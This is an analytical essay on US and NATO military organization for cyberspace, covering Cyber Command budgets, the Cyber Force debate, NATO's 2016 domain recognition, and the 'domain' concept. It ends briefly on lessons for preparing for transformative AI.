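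The $20.5 billion covers cybersecurity, cyber operations and research. Military Times' *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (2026) lists $12.1 billion for cybersecurity and $7.7 billion for operations, leaving about $0.7 billion, presumably for research. Well over half of the money would go to protecting networks, which has long had less prestige than attacking them.

The same article divides the $7.7 billion for operations into $4.1 billion for Cyber Command and $4.6 billion for other organizations, such as the NSA, but those amounts add up to $8.7 billion. The mistake is more likely to be in one of the two parts, because the operations total fits the official $20.5 billion. The difference is exactly $1 billion, which looks like a single-digit error. If so, Cyber Command would receive either $4.1 billion or $3.1 billion.

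MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*, an article based on the first budget documents, reports a lower figure for Cyber Command, about $2.1 billion of the $11.3 billion for cyber work across the department. Its figures add up, but they clearly cover a narrower set of activities than the $20.5 billion. Comparing the command's budget over time therefore requires checking which count each figure comes from.

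### Should cyberspace have its own service?

Cyber Command still depends on the military services for its people, and Congress has tried repeatedly to improve the arrangement. Representative Mike Gallagher said at a hearing in March 2023 that lawmakers had passed or proposed 24 pieces of legislation on the design and readiness of the cyber force since 2013, and another 45 on its workforce. That December, General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said that "all options are on the table, except the status quo."

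The Pentagon has chosen to keep the services in place and change how they supply cyber forces. On 6 November 2025 it announced Cyber Command 2.0, a new model for building more specialized and experienced teams. It conceded that the traditional way of recruiting and training, which suited the other domains, had not met the needs of cyberspace. In a video message in August 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the plan the largest transformation of the command in more than 16 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybercom 2.0*. He promised careers that would reward technical excellence and said cyber personnel were "warfighters", not merely support staff.

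The new pay system shows how hard the plan may be to carry out. In the summer of 2026 the department approved Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, which rewards people who reach the senior and master skill levels. In September Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, described it as part of a "total overhaul" of how the military builds its cyber force, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent*. A month later, days before the program's launch, service leaders were warning their people to expect pay cuts. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the department had let the services keep their older payments for another year, giving people time to improve their skills. Rewarding expertise is sensible, but cutting pay for some members is risky for a force that already has trouble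 keeping people.

Supporters of a separate service think that no plan of this kind will be enough. Their main argument rests on the word "domain." In every other domain, FDD points out, one service has the main responsibility for recruiting, training and equipping forces. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps all fly aircraft, for example, but the Air Force is chiefly responsible for air combat. No service has that responsibility in cyberspace. A cyber service could set one standard for recruits, promote people for technical skill and buy software without competing against ships and tanks for money.

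Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, object to treating the proposal as a judgment of Cyber Command's performance. The services supply its forces, so the command could be performing well with the people it has and still need a better source of personnel.

In June 2026 a commission organized by FDD and another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described how to create such a service. It would need at least 20,000 active-duty members, 3,500 to 5,000 members of the National Guard and 6,000 civilians, or about 30,000 people. All its uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers, as in the US Public Health Service, with no enlisted ranks. Military Times reports that the initial budget would be $10 billion to $11 billion, most or all of which the department already spends on cyber work elsewhere,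 and that setting up the service would take at least a year.

Two years earlier FDD had estimated that a cyber service would start with about 10,000 people. The two figures may count different jobs, but the gap suggests that supporters have not agreed on which specialists would move. Most people who work on the military's networks are outside the Cyber Mission Force, which makes up less than 3 percent of the department's cyberspace operations forces. If the new service took mainly attackers and threat hunters, the existing services would still run and repair their own networks. If it also took the network staff, the existing services would depend on another service to keep their ships, aircraft and headquarters connected, an arrangement they have resisted since the 1990s.

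Opponents can also argue that a new service would not create new experts. FDD itself acknowledges that the country is short of cyber specialists and that private employers can pay much more. A reorganization would occupy many of the leaders who are trying to make Cyber Command 2.0 work, while the command is running more missions than ever. Before his confirmation, Rudd warned against creating a Cyber Force. The Air Force's experience in 2010 is also a reason for caution, because converting its communications officers gave thousands of people a new title without giving most of them new skills.

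One alternative would make Cyber Command more like Special Operations Command, which has more control over its money and training but draws its people from the services. FDD rejects this model because special operations forces need skills specific to land, sea or air, and it sees no equivalent need in cyber forces. This goes too far, because defending a warship's control systems requires some knowledge of warships, although breaking into a foreign server probably requires no such specialized knowledge. The comparison therefore works better for some defensive teams than for offensive ones. Another proposal would have Cyber Command recruit and train its own forces, but FDD argues that this would overload a commander who also runs the NSA.

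People also disagree about where to put a new cyber service. Inside the Department of the Army, it could use an existing bureaucracy and start faster, as the Space Force did in the Department of the Air Force, but Army leaders might give it low priority. A separate military department would give it more independence but require more new administration.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Army option as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected it in June, so the full Senate did not decide the question (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). The committee did advance other provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources (Novelly, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*). Congress had already ordered the National Academies to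 study a separate service, which gave undecided members a reason to wait.

The Senate committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9 on 12 June, a week after the House Armed Services Committee approved its own version 44 to 12. The Senate version would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, who would also be the department's chief information officer and principal cyber adviser. That would put one civilian over most of the department's cyber policy but leave recruiting and training with the services.

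By mid-November Congress had not agreed on a final bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total defense spending and military action against Iran. Democrats won control of both chambers for the term that begins in January 2027, so Gillibrand, a Democrat, may have more influence over the next defense bill. The services will keep supplying Cyber Command's people until Congress acts.

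## Why did NATO wait until 2016?

NATO recognized cyberspace as a domain of operations in July 2016, twelve years after the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had done so. The alliance, which joins the United States and Canada with 30 European countries, has few forces of its own. It relies on its members for most of what it needs for an operation, much as Cyber Command relies on the services for its people. Its main decision-making body, the North Atlantic Council, acts only when every member agrees.

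### Protecting its own networks

Hackers attacked NATO's networks in 1999, while the alliance was bombing Yugoslavia over its campaign in Kosovo. In The CyberWire's *How an alliance evolves in cyberspace*, the NATO official Sorin Ducaru recalled that the alliance then regarded the subject as "a purely technical issue."

NATO's leaders first took up cyber defense at their 2002 summit in Prague. Laura Brent, a NATO official interviewed by Kucukaksoy and Hutson (2024), said the decision recognized a need for better technical defenses. The alliance then created a team to protect its networks around the clock, according to Defence24's *Evolution of the cyber within NATO*. At their 2006 summit in Riga, the leaders promised to improve "protection of our key information systems against cyber-attack," as quoted by the foreign affairs site Australian Outlook.

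These decisions mainly covered the systems NATO itself used. Members were responsible for protecting their own ministries, banks and telephone companies. This division had a basis in Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty, which requires members to maintain their ability to defend themselves. But it did not settle what the alliance would do if someone attacked a member's civilian networks.

### Estonia in 2007

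Estonia joined NATO in 2004 and proposed a cyber defense center that same year. Estonian officials say the alliance repeatedly ignored their warnings about cyberattacks, according to UK Defence Journal's *Three days in Tallinn*. "Ignored" may be too strong, because the NATO commander responsible for modernizing its forces approved the center's concept in 2006, according to the center's own account, CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. But the center did not yet exist when the attacks came.

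The cyberattacks on Estonia began on 27 April 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn and riots broke out. For 21 days attackers disrupted online banking, email, internet providers and government bodies. They relied mostly on denial of service, sending systems so much traffic that they couldn't respond to real users. At the peak, four million packets reached Estonia's network every second. Most of the malicious traffic was of Russian-language origin. Russia denied involvement and refused to help investigators.

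Under Article 5 of the treaty, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and each takes whatever action it thinks necessary. Estonia did not invoke it. Its defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said at the time that NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action. The attacks had only temporary effects and did not kill anyone or destroy anything physical. Nobody could prove that a government was responsible, since the language of the traffic could not show whether it came from an intelligence officer or an angry volunteer. Any of these points would have made it hard to persuade 25 other governments that Estonia was under armed attack.

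### From a policy to a domain

NATO adopted its first cyber defense policy about eight months after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, and its leaders endorsed it at a summit in Bucharest in April 2008. The policy divided responsibility between NATO and its members, set mandatory standards for defense, and committed the alliance to help any member that asked for it during an attack. That October NATO accredited a center that Estonia had proposed, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). The center conducts research, training and exercises but commands no forces. It is best known for the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations.

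In November 2010, six months after US Cyber Command began operating, NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the alliance's purpose and main tasks. They listed cyberattacks among the threats to members and promised to use NATO's planning process to coordinate members' cyber defenses. But the subject was still minor, and the word "cyber" appears only five times in the document.

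The largest commitment came at the Wales summit in September 2014, when NATO leaders made cyber defense part of collective defense. This meant that a cyberattack could lead to the use of Article 5. The leaders also agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and that a cyberattack could do as much harm as a conventional one, according to a NATO fact sheet (2018).

NATO members did not define how serious a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a collective response, leaving the North Atlantic Council to decide case by case. A published threshold would have told adversaries how much they could do without risking such a response, and members would have had to agree on one. But without a threshold, a member cannot know in advance whether its allies will consider an attack on it serious enough.

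At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO's leaders recognized cyberspace as a domain and said the alliance's defenses there had to be as good as those against attacks by land, sea or air. In the same passage of their communiqué, quoted in Security Affairs' *NATO Warsaw summit 2016, what about cyber security?*, they reaffirmed that NATO's mandate was defensive. Domain status gave NATO's commanders a reason to include networks in their planning and training, as they already did with other forces.

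The leaders also signed a Cyber Defence Pledge, in which each member promised to strengthen its own national networks. *NATO's Cyber Defence after Warsaw* (2016), a commentary from the Estonian think tank ICDS, points out that the alliance's top priority until then had been protecting its own systems. The pledge set no minimum level of spending, so it depended on members' willingness to keep it.

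### Why it took nine years after Estonia

One explanation is that NATO was busy. *Lagging colossus or a mature cyberalliance*, an article that defends the alliance's record, argues that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the admission of new members in 2004 kept cyber defense from being a top priority. This explains the years before 2007 better than the nine years after, when a member had already suffered a cyberattack, although the war in Afghanistan continued to occupy NATO until the end of 2014.

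Most members also had little to contribute. In 2007, only three of NATO's 26 members had a military organization with authority over cyber operations, according to the dataset in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020). The stronger members had reason to worry that the others would rely on them. *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (Crowther, 2026) explains that the alliance helps members build their own defenses, but does not provide them, to prevent "free riding in cyberspace." The Cyber Defence Pledge had the same purpose, which may be why the leaders adopted it at the same summit where they recognized cyberspace as a domain.

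The need for consensus made such worries harder to overcome, because one reluctant government could hold up all the others. But NATO still adopted a policy within months of the attacks on Estonia, so the need for consensus seems to have delayed expensive or risky commitments much more than cheap, low-risk ones.

Members with offensive cyber tools did not want to show them to more than two dozen allies, because of the same secrecy that restricted discussion inside the US government. This explains why NATO has no offensive cyber force, but it probably did not determine when the alliance recognized cyberspace as a domain. When the allies did so at Warsaw in 2016, they kept NATO's mandate defensive, so no member had to hand over its tools.

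Fear of escalation probably mattered more. If the flood of traffic against Estonia in 2007 had counted as an armed attack, NATO would have had to either confront a nuclear-armed Russia over blocked websites or break its central promise to defend its members. Deciding case by case whether a cyberattack triggered that promise avoided both outcomes, but the allies took seven years to agree to this approach. They recognized cyberspace as a domain less than two years later.

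Russia's actions best explain why agreement came when it did. The Wales summit took place six months after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. Crowther describes Warsaw as the first summit after the allies had absorbed the initial lessons of Russian operations in Ukraine. According to NATO (2016), the leaders recognized cyberspace as a domain in the working session where they also agreed to send four battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. By then the allies were again planning for an attack on a member, and adding networks to those plans was easier than starting such planning for networks alone would have been.

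### The US and space compared

The United States took seven years after Eligible Receiver to reach the point where the Joint Chiefs referred to cyberspace as a domain. NATO took nine years after the attacks on Estonia, which is not much longer given that 28 governments had to agree. Counting from the Kosovo attacks of 1999, it took seventeen. NATO also had an advantage the Joint Chiefs had lacked, because its most powerful member had already used the idea for more than a decade.

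NATO appears to have recognized space as an operational domain much faster than cyberspace. Its foreign ministers did so in November 2019, five months after the alliance adopted its first space policy. For cyberspace, the time from first policy to recognition was about eight and a half years. But NATO had been using communications satellites since the 1970s, so its recognition of space was slow if measured from the start of military use.

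When the allies recognized space as a domain in 2019, they also had a precedent. At Warsaw they had recognized cyberspace while keeping a defensive mandate and relying on members' own equipment. They did not agree until 2021 that an attack in space could lead to the use of Article 5, whereas for cyberspace they had agreed on Article 5 first. In principle, they could therefore have recognized cyberspace before settling what would count as an attack. In 2007, though, the question of Article 5 arose first, because a member had just been attacked.

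### Did members wait for NATO?

Blessing's data show that many did not. These are some of the forces in the dataset:

| Year | Country and organization |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Denmark, an army electronic warfare company; Estonia, a center within a signals battalion |
| 2011 | France, a cyber defense cell |
| 2012 | Norway, a Cyber Defence Force |
| 2013 | United Kingdom, Spain and Turkey, cyber commands |
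| 2014 | Netherlands, a Defence Cyber Command |
| 2016 | *NATO recognizes the domain at Warsaw* |
| 2017 | Germany, a Cyber and Information Domain Service; Italy, a joint command; Belgium, a center within military intelligence |
| 2018 | Estonia, a Cyber Command |

By 2018, 23 of NATO's 29 members had a cyber force, compared with roughly a quarter of other countries with armed forces. Members are richer on average, so this does not prove that NATO encouraged them to create one. Worldwide, the number of countries with a cyber force rose from 25 in 2010 to 48 in 2015 and 61 in 2018. That is between four and five new forces a year both before and after 2015, so there is no sign that the 2016 Warsaw summit sped up their creation.

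The dates depend on Blessing's definition. It counts small units inside older organizations, such as a Danish army company, but excludes reservists and teams that only respond to incidents, so it leaves out the volunteer cyber unit in Estonia's national defense league. Larger organizations often came later. *Preparing for Cyber Conflict* (Pernik 2018) names eight allies besides the United States with standalone cyber commands or services, and four of them (Estonia, France, Germany and Italy) created theirs after the Warsaw summit. Most of the spread therefore began before the alliance acted, though some members gave cyber forces a higher rank only afterward.

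A country could have a cyber command and still be unable to use it. The Dutch command was meant to support other forces in wartime, but it could not legally scout foreign networks in peacetime. The military intelligence service had that authority, and it could not easily hand over its access because an operator also needs to know the target well. Dutch officers complained that their specialists had too few real operations to learn from. By 2018, 23 NATO members had cyber forces, but far fewer could carry out a serious attack.

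### What changed after Warsaw

In November 2017 defense ministers decided to create a Cyber Operations Centre at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, wanted to include cyber operations in all of the alliance's planning, according to AFCEA. The center can ask for offensive help, but the member that provides it keeps control of the tools and the people using them. NATO calls this "sovereign cyber effects." By October 2018 five allies had offered their capabilities on these terms, including the Netherlands, despite the limits on its command.

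The arrangement lets a commander benefit from an attack without learning how it works. But it makes planning harder, because the commander can't easily compare the tools on offer and depends on a government that may refuse. NATO still says it conducts no offensive cyber operations itself.

Members also disagree about what their forces are for. Marrone and Sabatino (2021), in *Cyber Defence in NATO Countries*, found no common approach among the major allies. The United States, Britain and France favored more active methods, while others preferred to focus on defense. This matters because defenders often must work in networks outside their own country, and an ally may object to finding another ally's operators in its systems.

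NATO's own cyber defense teams were also "dispersed all over the alliance," Brigadier General Sam Raeves, a NATO staff officer, told NextGen Defense. At their 2024 Washington summit, the allies agreed to create an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, headquartered in Mons. It will combine the Cyber Operations Centre with the organization that protects NATO's networks and a branch that analyzes threats. Raeves said joining these teams would help them share information. Crowther expects the center by 2028, more than ten years after the Warsaw summit.

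The alliance has also become more prepared to help members under attack. At its 2023 summit in Vilnius, it launched a system that lets allies offer one another remote help during a major incident. According to Janes, a defense publisher, NATO first practiced using the system in 2025 as part of a larger exercise, and 29 of the 32 members took part.

In July 2026 the North Atlantic Council condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" (*Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council*, 2026). The allies said they were prepared to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing" (Bir, *NATO condemns Russia's 'malicious' cyber activities*, 2026). This is firmer language than NATO used about Estonia in 2007, when it did not publicly blame Russia. But as at Wales, the allies did not commit to any particular response.

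The alliance also relies on systems it doesn't control. At its annual cyber defense conference on 18 November, NATO acknowledged that it increasingly depends on civilian and commercial networks to communicate and move forces, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, called for realistic exercises to decide whose needs would come first in a crisis and how companies would provide extra help.

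## Was recognition really too slow, and was "domain" the right answer?

NATO's nine-year delay after Estonia and the Pentagon's twelve-year delay after Eligible Receiver were too long only if moving sooner would have left their forces better off. People who tell the usual story assume that it would have, and that "domain" was the right idea to adopt. An opinion article on CyberScoop, for example, says the US military has "fumbled badly with cyber" and that no other domain has emerged so poorly in the Pentagon's planning.

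### Aircraft and satellites

The United States was slow to reorganize for air and space too.

| Arena and starting point | One command for its forces | Separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Air, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 | 1935, for the Army's combat aircraft at home (32 years) | 1947 (44 years) |
| Space, from the first satellite in 1957 | 1985 (28 years) | 2019 (62 years) |
| Cyberspace, from the first link of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969 | 2009 (40 years) | None by 2026 (57 years) |
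| Cyberspace, from the spread of the internet in the mid-1990s | 2009 (about 14 years) | None by 2026 (about 30 years) |

Cyber Command took longer to create than its counterparts if the count starts in 1969, but half as long as the space command if it starts in the mid-1990s. The later date is fairer, because there was little for a foreign military to attack until the world's networks were connected. Warner also dates the modern security problem to the 1990s. The Pentagon set up and then reshuffled headquarters for space as well as cyberspace. It merged its space command into Strategic Command in 2002 and did not re-create it until 2019.

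By this comparison, twelve years was ordinary for the US military, but it may still have been too slow. The long wait over aircraft may also have been a mistake. Britain had the same technology and created an independent air force in 1918, 29 years before the United States. But its example doesn't prove that faster is better. The new service took over the navy's aircraft, and historians often blame this for the outdated planes on British carriers in 1939, the year the navy got its aircraft back. A twelve-year delay may also have mattered more in cyberspace, because software changes faster than aircraft did.

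How fast a military should move also depends on how much the new arena matters. Martin Libicki (2014), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that nothing about cyberspace suggested that cyber war would be nearly as revolutionary as airpower. If he is right, the Pentagon could reasonably have taken longer to adapt to networks than to bombers. Warner concedes that the Joint Chiefs' use of "domain" in 2004 might look "rather premature" from the perspective of 2021, though he adds that it followed almost two decades of debate.

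### Libicki's objection to the word

Advocates of cyber forces had made large claims for the domain idea. Lani Kass, who led the Air Force's cyberspace task force, compared cyberspace to air, space, land and sea, and treated the whole electromagnetic spectrum as an area in which forces could maneuver, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain*. In *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), Libicki rejected the idea that cyberspace was the new high ground on which success everywhere else depended.

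His argument starts from the premise that people built cyberspace and can change it. A pilot can't alter the air to keep an enemy out, but the owner of a network can close a security hole or disconnect a machine. An attacker therefore doesn't control territory, and depends on flaws in particular systems that the owner may fix. On this view, defense is mostly engineering systems to resist attack, and offense is reverse engineering, or studying someone else's system to find out how it might fail.

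*misleading cyber metaphors* (2015), a blog post by a former National War College teacher, quotes Libicki on what goes wrong when officers think of cyberspace as a domain. They turn to familiar ideas such as control, maneuver and superiority, and neglect engineering. They also put defending the network ahead of completing the mission, although a unit might do better to prepare to work without the network. And they copy the usual military structure, in which enlisted members outnumber officers by more than four to one. That structure suits work that can become routine, and Libicki doubted that cyber operations could. He wanted the military to decide which skills it needed and then recruit for them, whatever hierarchy resulted.

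Other military writers shared some of these doubts. Major Sean Butler (2013), in *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought*, argued that the struggle for recognition had led the Air Force to think about cyberspace through analogies with the older domains. This may best explain the word's appeal, since a comparison with air and sea helps persuade generals that networks matter, even if it is a poor guide to running them. Patrick Duggan, in *To Operationalize Cyber, Humanize the Design*, pointed out that private and commercial owners hold about 90 percent of the internet, so no military could secure it all or had a mandate to try. He wanted each Army branch to develop its own uses for cyber operations. For example, infantry might probe local networks as they advanced through a city, while a logistics battalion might remove malware from a port's control systems. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an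 Analogy, Not a Domain* objects that the label puts cyber operations in "too small a box."

Some of what Libicki feared did happen. In 2013 Keith Alexander told Congress that Cyber Command's offense was the best in the world and praised its "technological and operational superiority." But the "domain" label did not lead the Pentagon to neglect defense. Defense accounts for more than half of the cyber teams it planned and more than half of its 2027 cyberspace budget request. The label did not settle personnel questions either. The commission that designed a cyber service in 2026 accepted that cyberspace was a domain and still proposed a force with no enlisted ranks.

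### Was any of it war?

Around the time Libicki was writing, the political scientist Thomas Rid challenged the idea of cyber war itself. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, he defined an act of cyber war as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code. "Instrumental" means that the attacker uses force to get something, such as a change in the victim's policy. Rid found that none of the known cases was an act of war on its own. He classified politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are as old as war.

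The intrusions of the previous decade fit Rid's categories well. Moonlight Maze and Titan Rain were espionage, and the 2007 attacks on Estonia were at most sabotage. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, was sabotage too. But Rid's argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "cyber war" than to the word "domain." A domain is a place where militaries operate, and space is considered one even though nobody has fought a war only there. *Cyber Operations Can Supplement a War, but They Cannot Be the War* (Libicki, 2012) is compatible with both Rid's argument and the use of "domain." Libicki thought the military had to protect its high-tech systems as carefully as it handles explosives, but that a force short of firepower could not exploit the temporary confusion its hackers caused.

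Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University who had spent a year as a visiting scholar at the NSA and Cyber Command, developed Rid's point about espionage in a debate that Chesney, Smeets and colleagues published as *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* (2020). Rovner argued that rival states mostly use networks to steal information, protect their own and corrupt the other side's, as spy agencies always have. If he is right, Robert Gourley, the naval intelligence officer who in the 1990s expected computers to be useful mainly for spying, was closer to the truth than the colleagues who talked about cyberwarriors. The military should also define success differently, because an intelligence contest, unlike a war, can go on indefinitely, and Cyber Command could never win it.

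Michael Warner, who took part in the same debate, replied that secrecy keeps intelligence operations small, while cyberspace lets states act on a scale that spies could not manage. By the end of the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that posed as ordinary Americans online, could reach millions of people in the United States. This scale is a good reason to doubt that all cyber operations are intelligence work, but it does not make them warfighting, since the agency used social media posts. Warner also objected that modern intelligence services grew up inside armed forces, so calling an activity intelligence does not make it any less military.

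War on the Rocks' *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2021) distinguishes espionage, such as the SolarWinds breach that exposed US government agencies and hundreds of large companies, from covert action, such as Russian election meddling. Better defenses might prevent another breach like SolarWinds, but election meddling might call for a signal to Moscow.

Warner's stronger reply is about defense and builds on Rumsfeld's idea of running networks like a damaged ship. Forces can't do without their networks and someone is always trying to get in, so the military has to operate them under attack. In 2013 intruders got into the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which had replaced more than a thousand older networks. Vice Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led the Navy's cyber command, said he had ordered a response that went well beyond expelling them. His successor,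 Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, said the next year that the Navy was under some kind of threat every day, and that understanding of the problem became "a lot more spotty" further down the ranks.

Libicki's and Warner's views are more compatible than they seem. Engineers can reduce the number of ways into a network, but commanders still have to decide what to disconnect when an intruder gets through. The need for those decisions is a better argument for an operational headquarters than any comparison with the sea or sky, and it applies whether or not cyberspace is called a domain.

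### Cyber effects in actual wars

In *Warfighting in Cyberspace*, Rovner (2021) accepted that states would use cyber operations in war but challenged the hope that they would make victory quick and cheap. Since the Gulf War, US forces have opened campaigns by striking the enemy's communications and intelligence systems, and a cyberattack looks like a cleaner way to do this.

A commander can fire a missile at almost anything in range, but malicious code works only against the system it was written for. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of that system, which Rovner calls "hard to obtain and easy to lose." A routine update, a changed firewall setting or a flood in a server room can end access that took months to gain. Defenders also become more careful once a war starts.

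The campaign against the Islamic State provides one of the few public examples with numbers. The coalition knew where the group's main command posts were but not its alternates. It used cyber and space capabilities to make the main posts unusable instead of bombing them. When the commanders moved, they revealed the alternate posts, and the coalition struck those first and then the main ones. According to Warner, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, called the operation a success but said it had taken weeks to plan for about a week of benefit. The operation also depended on aircraft and missiles, as Libicki would have predicted.

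Russia's war in Ukraine has been a much larger test. When the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The attack was well timed, but Ukraine's forces went on fighting. *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that cyber operations have not been the decisive or primary tool in the conflict. They have added to the friction of war by disrupting infrastructure and communications and by spreading each side's account of events. Many of the cyber tools later turned up in at least 25 other countries. The satellite attack also cut off users across Europe and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Rovner had warned of this kind of damage to third parties.

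He had also worried that states would attack power and water systems because they are easier to hit than military networks. Such attacks would be meant to frighten civilians into demanding peace, as the Italian airpower theorist Giulio Douhet predicted in the 1920s that bombing cities would do. Civilians in the Second World War endured far worse than a blackout without forcing their governments to surrender, and Rovner saw little reason to expect a different result from hacking.

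Even an attack that worked as planned could make a war harder to end. Cutting an enemy's communications may leave nobody able to order all its forces to stop. An enemy that fears losing control of its weapons may escalate early. A victor that won with few losses will struggle to convince the loser that it won't attack again. These are deductions, since no two states with advanced cyber forces have fought a major war.

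### The Pearl Harbor that has not happened

In October 2012 Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta warned that a coordinated series of attacks on infrastructure "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor." He said intruders had already entered the control systems of some chemical, electricity and water plants, and were seeking tools that could cause destruction and loss of life. He had firmer evidence for the intrusions than for his forecast. In 2015 Rogers, by then head of Cyber Command, said that adversaries could hold American infrastructure at risk. But fourteen years after Panetta's speech, nobody is known to have carried out an attack like the one he described.

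This does not prove him wrong. Foreign governments may have held back because they feared US retaliation, or they may be saving their access for a war. Alexander thought the United States could deter major attacks by other states, but not constant low-level intrusions. Still, a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so it is hard to learn much from one.

Alexander acknowledged in 2014 that experts had misjudged the danger. He told Congress that when he took over the NSA in 2005, many people thought of cyber operations as the equivalent of either nuclear exchanges or commando raids. They had not fully foreseen intruders who would stay in networks for months and have to be found and removed repeatedly. Even officials who recognized the threat early had therefore misunderstood much of it, and a command based on their understanding in 1998 might have prepared for the wrong kind of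 conflict.

Histories of the subject tend to leave out the other warnings officials faced because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. Eligible Receiver now looks like a clear warning because intruders later broke into military networks. But officials in 1997 had many other warnings to consider and could not know which would come true. The Pentagon's chief information officer, for instance, ranked the Year 2000 bug above information assurance. The bug caused little damage, partly because organizations spent heavily on fixing it, and few people now credit those who warned of it with foresight. To judge the Pentagon fairly, historians have to ask how reliable such warnings were overall, including those that came to nothing.

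Eligible Receiver passes that test better than most because the red team actually broke into working headquarters, but the accompanying forecasts of paralyzed cities fail it.

### What the delay cost

No public evidence shows that the United States lost a battle or a service member because it didn't create Cyber Command before 2009. The known losses are mostly stolen files and time spent cleaning up, and an earlier reorganization would have prevented only some of them.

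Earlier recognition would probably have helped most by speeding up the response to intrusions. If the Pentagon had merged its offensive and defensive cyber forces in 2004 instead of separating them, cleaning up agent.btz might have taken less than 14 months, though simple precautions could have done as much good.

The delay probably also left the military with less experience. An earlier start might have given Cyber Command a trained force and practice working with other agencies before the campaign against the Islamic State. But the agencies whose objections slowed Operation Glowing Symphony might have objected just as much to an older command.

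Most of the other losses would have happened anyway. The Titan Rain intruders took files from contractors and laboratories that no military commander could direct. Most of the break-ins that the Air Force studied in 1999 came from poor maintenance, which creating Cyber Command did not fix. The command already existed when intruders got into the Navy's network in 2013, and it had been operating for ten years when the SolarWinds breach came to light. It may have limited the damage in both cases, but a combined command does not stop skilled spies from getting in.

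Warner makes the strongest claim for the command's value, writing that the United States would have been in a grave position in 2020 if it had abandoned or greatly slowed its military cyber work after the middle of the 2000s. He is Cyber Command's historian and not a neutral judge, but the claim is reasonable, since foreign hackers would not have stopped. It supports having built the command by about 2010 but is little evidence on whether the country needed it in 2000. He considers the command's offensive achievements "more modest."

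GovCIO Media's *DOD Can No Longer Assume Superiority in Digital Warfare, Officials Warn* (2025) reports that Rear Admiral Dennis Velez, the command's acting deputy commander, said the department could no longer assume it had an edge in anything it did. His remark gives critics of the Pentagon's pace little support, because he was talking about the whole department, including areas where the United States had organized early, and he blamed competitors' improvement.

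Moving faster could also have had drawbacks. Warner thinks the command's creation and growth probably persuaded other governments to build military cyber forces. Many would have done so anyway, but a US cyber command in the late 1990s might have led them to start sooner, when US military networks were even easier to break into.

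## What can the cyber case teach about recognizing transformative AI?

Nobody can show that the United States lost a battle because it did not order a cyber command until 2009. A similar delay might do more harm with transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and security about as much as the industrial revolution did. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who had helped the Pentagon set up its AI office, said he worried that the government was not well prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human or superhuman intelligence. He did not claim to know when, or whether, it would arrive.

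Few writers seem to have compared the cyber and AI cases in detail. Richard Danzig, who was President Clinton's secretary of the Navy, comes closest. His *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025) draws ten broader propositions from a case study of AI's current effect on network security. It is not about the history of Cyber Command. But in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said the Defense Department already knew that AI mattered and now had to "get out of bed," advice that would also have suited the Pentagon after Eligible Receiver.

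Danzig urges quick action because AI helps both to attack software and to repair it. Whoever uses it first can fix their own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant tools in an opponent's, but the advantage is "perishable." He also thinks officials use the expected arrival of AGI as an excuse to wait. He expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, with no single moment when AGI arrives. If he is right, there may never be an equivalent of June 1997, when the evidence became hard to dispute.

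His co-interviewer Teddy Collins, who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, asked how a department with limited capacity should divide its effort between ordinary automation and much stranger possibilities. Danzig answered that the expertise built for the first would help with the second. The cyber case only partly supports him. Officers who worked early on network defense gained useful skills, but Keith Alexander later admitted that experts had still misjudged what kind of conflict was coming.

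### Names and committees

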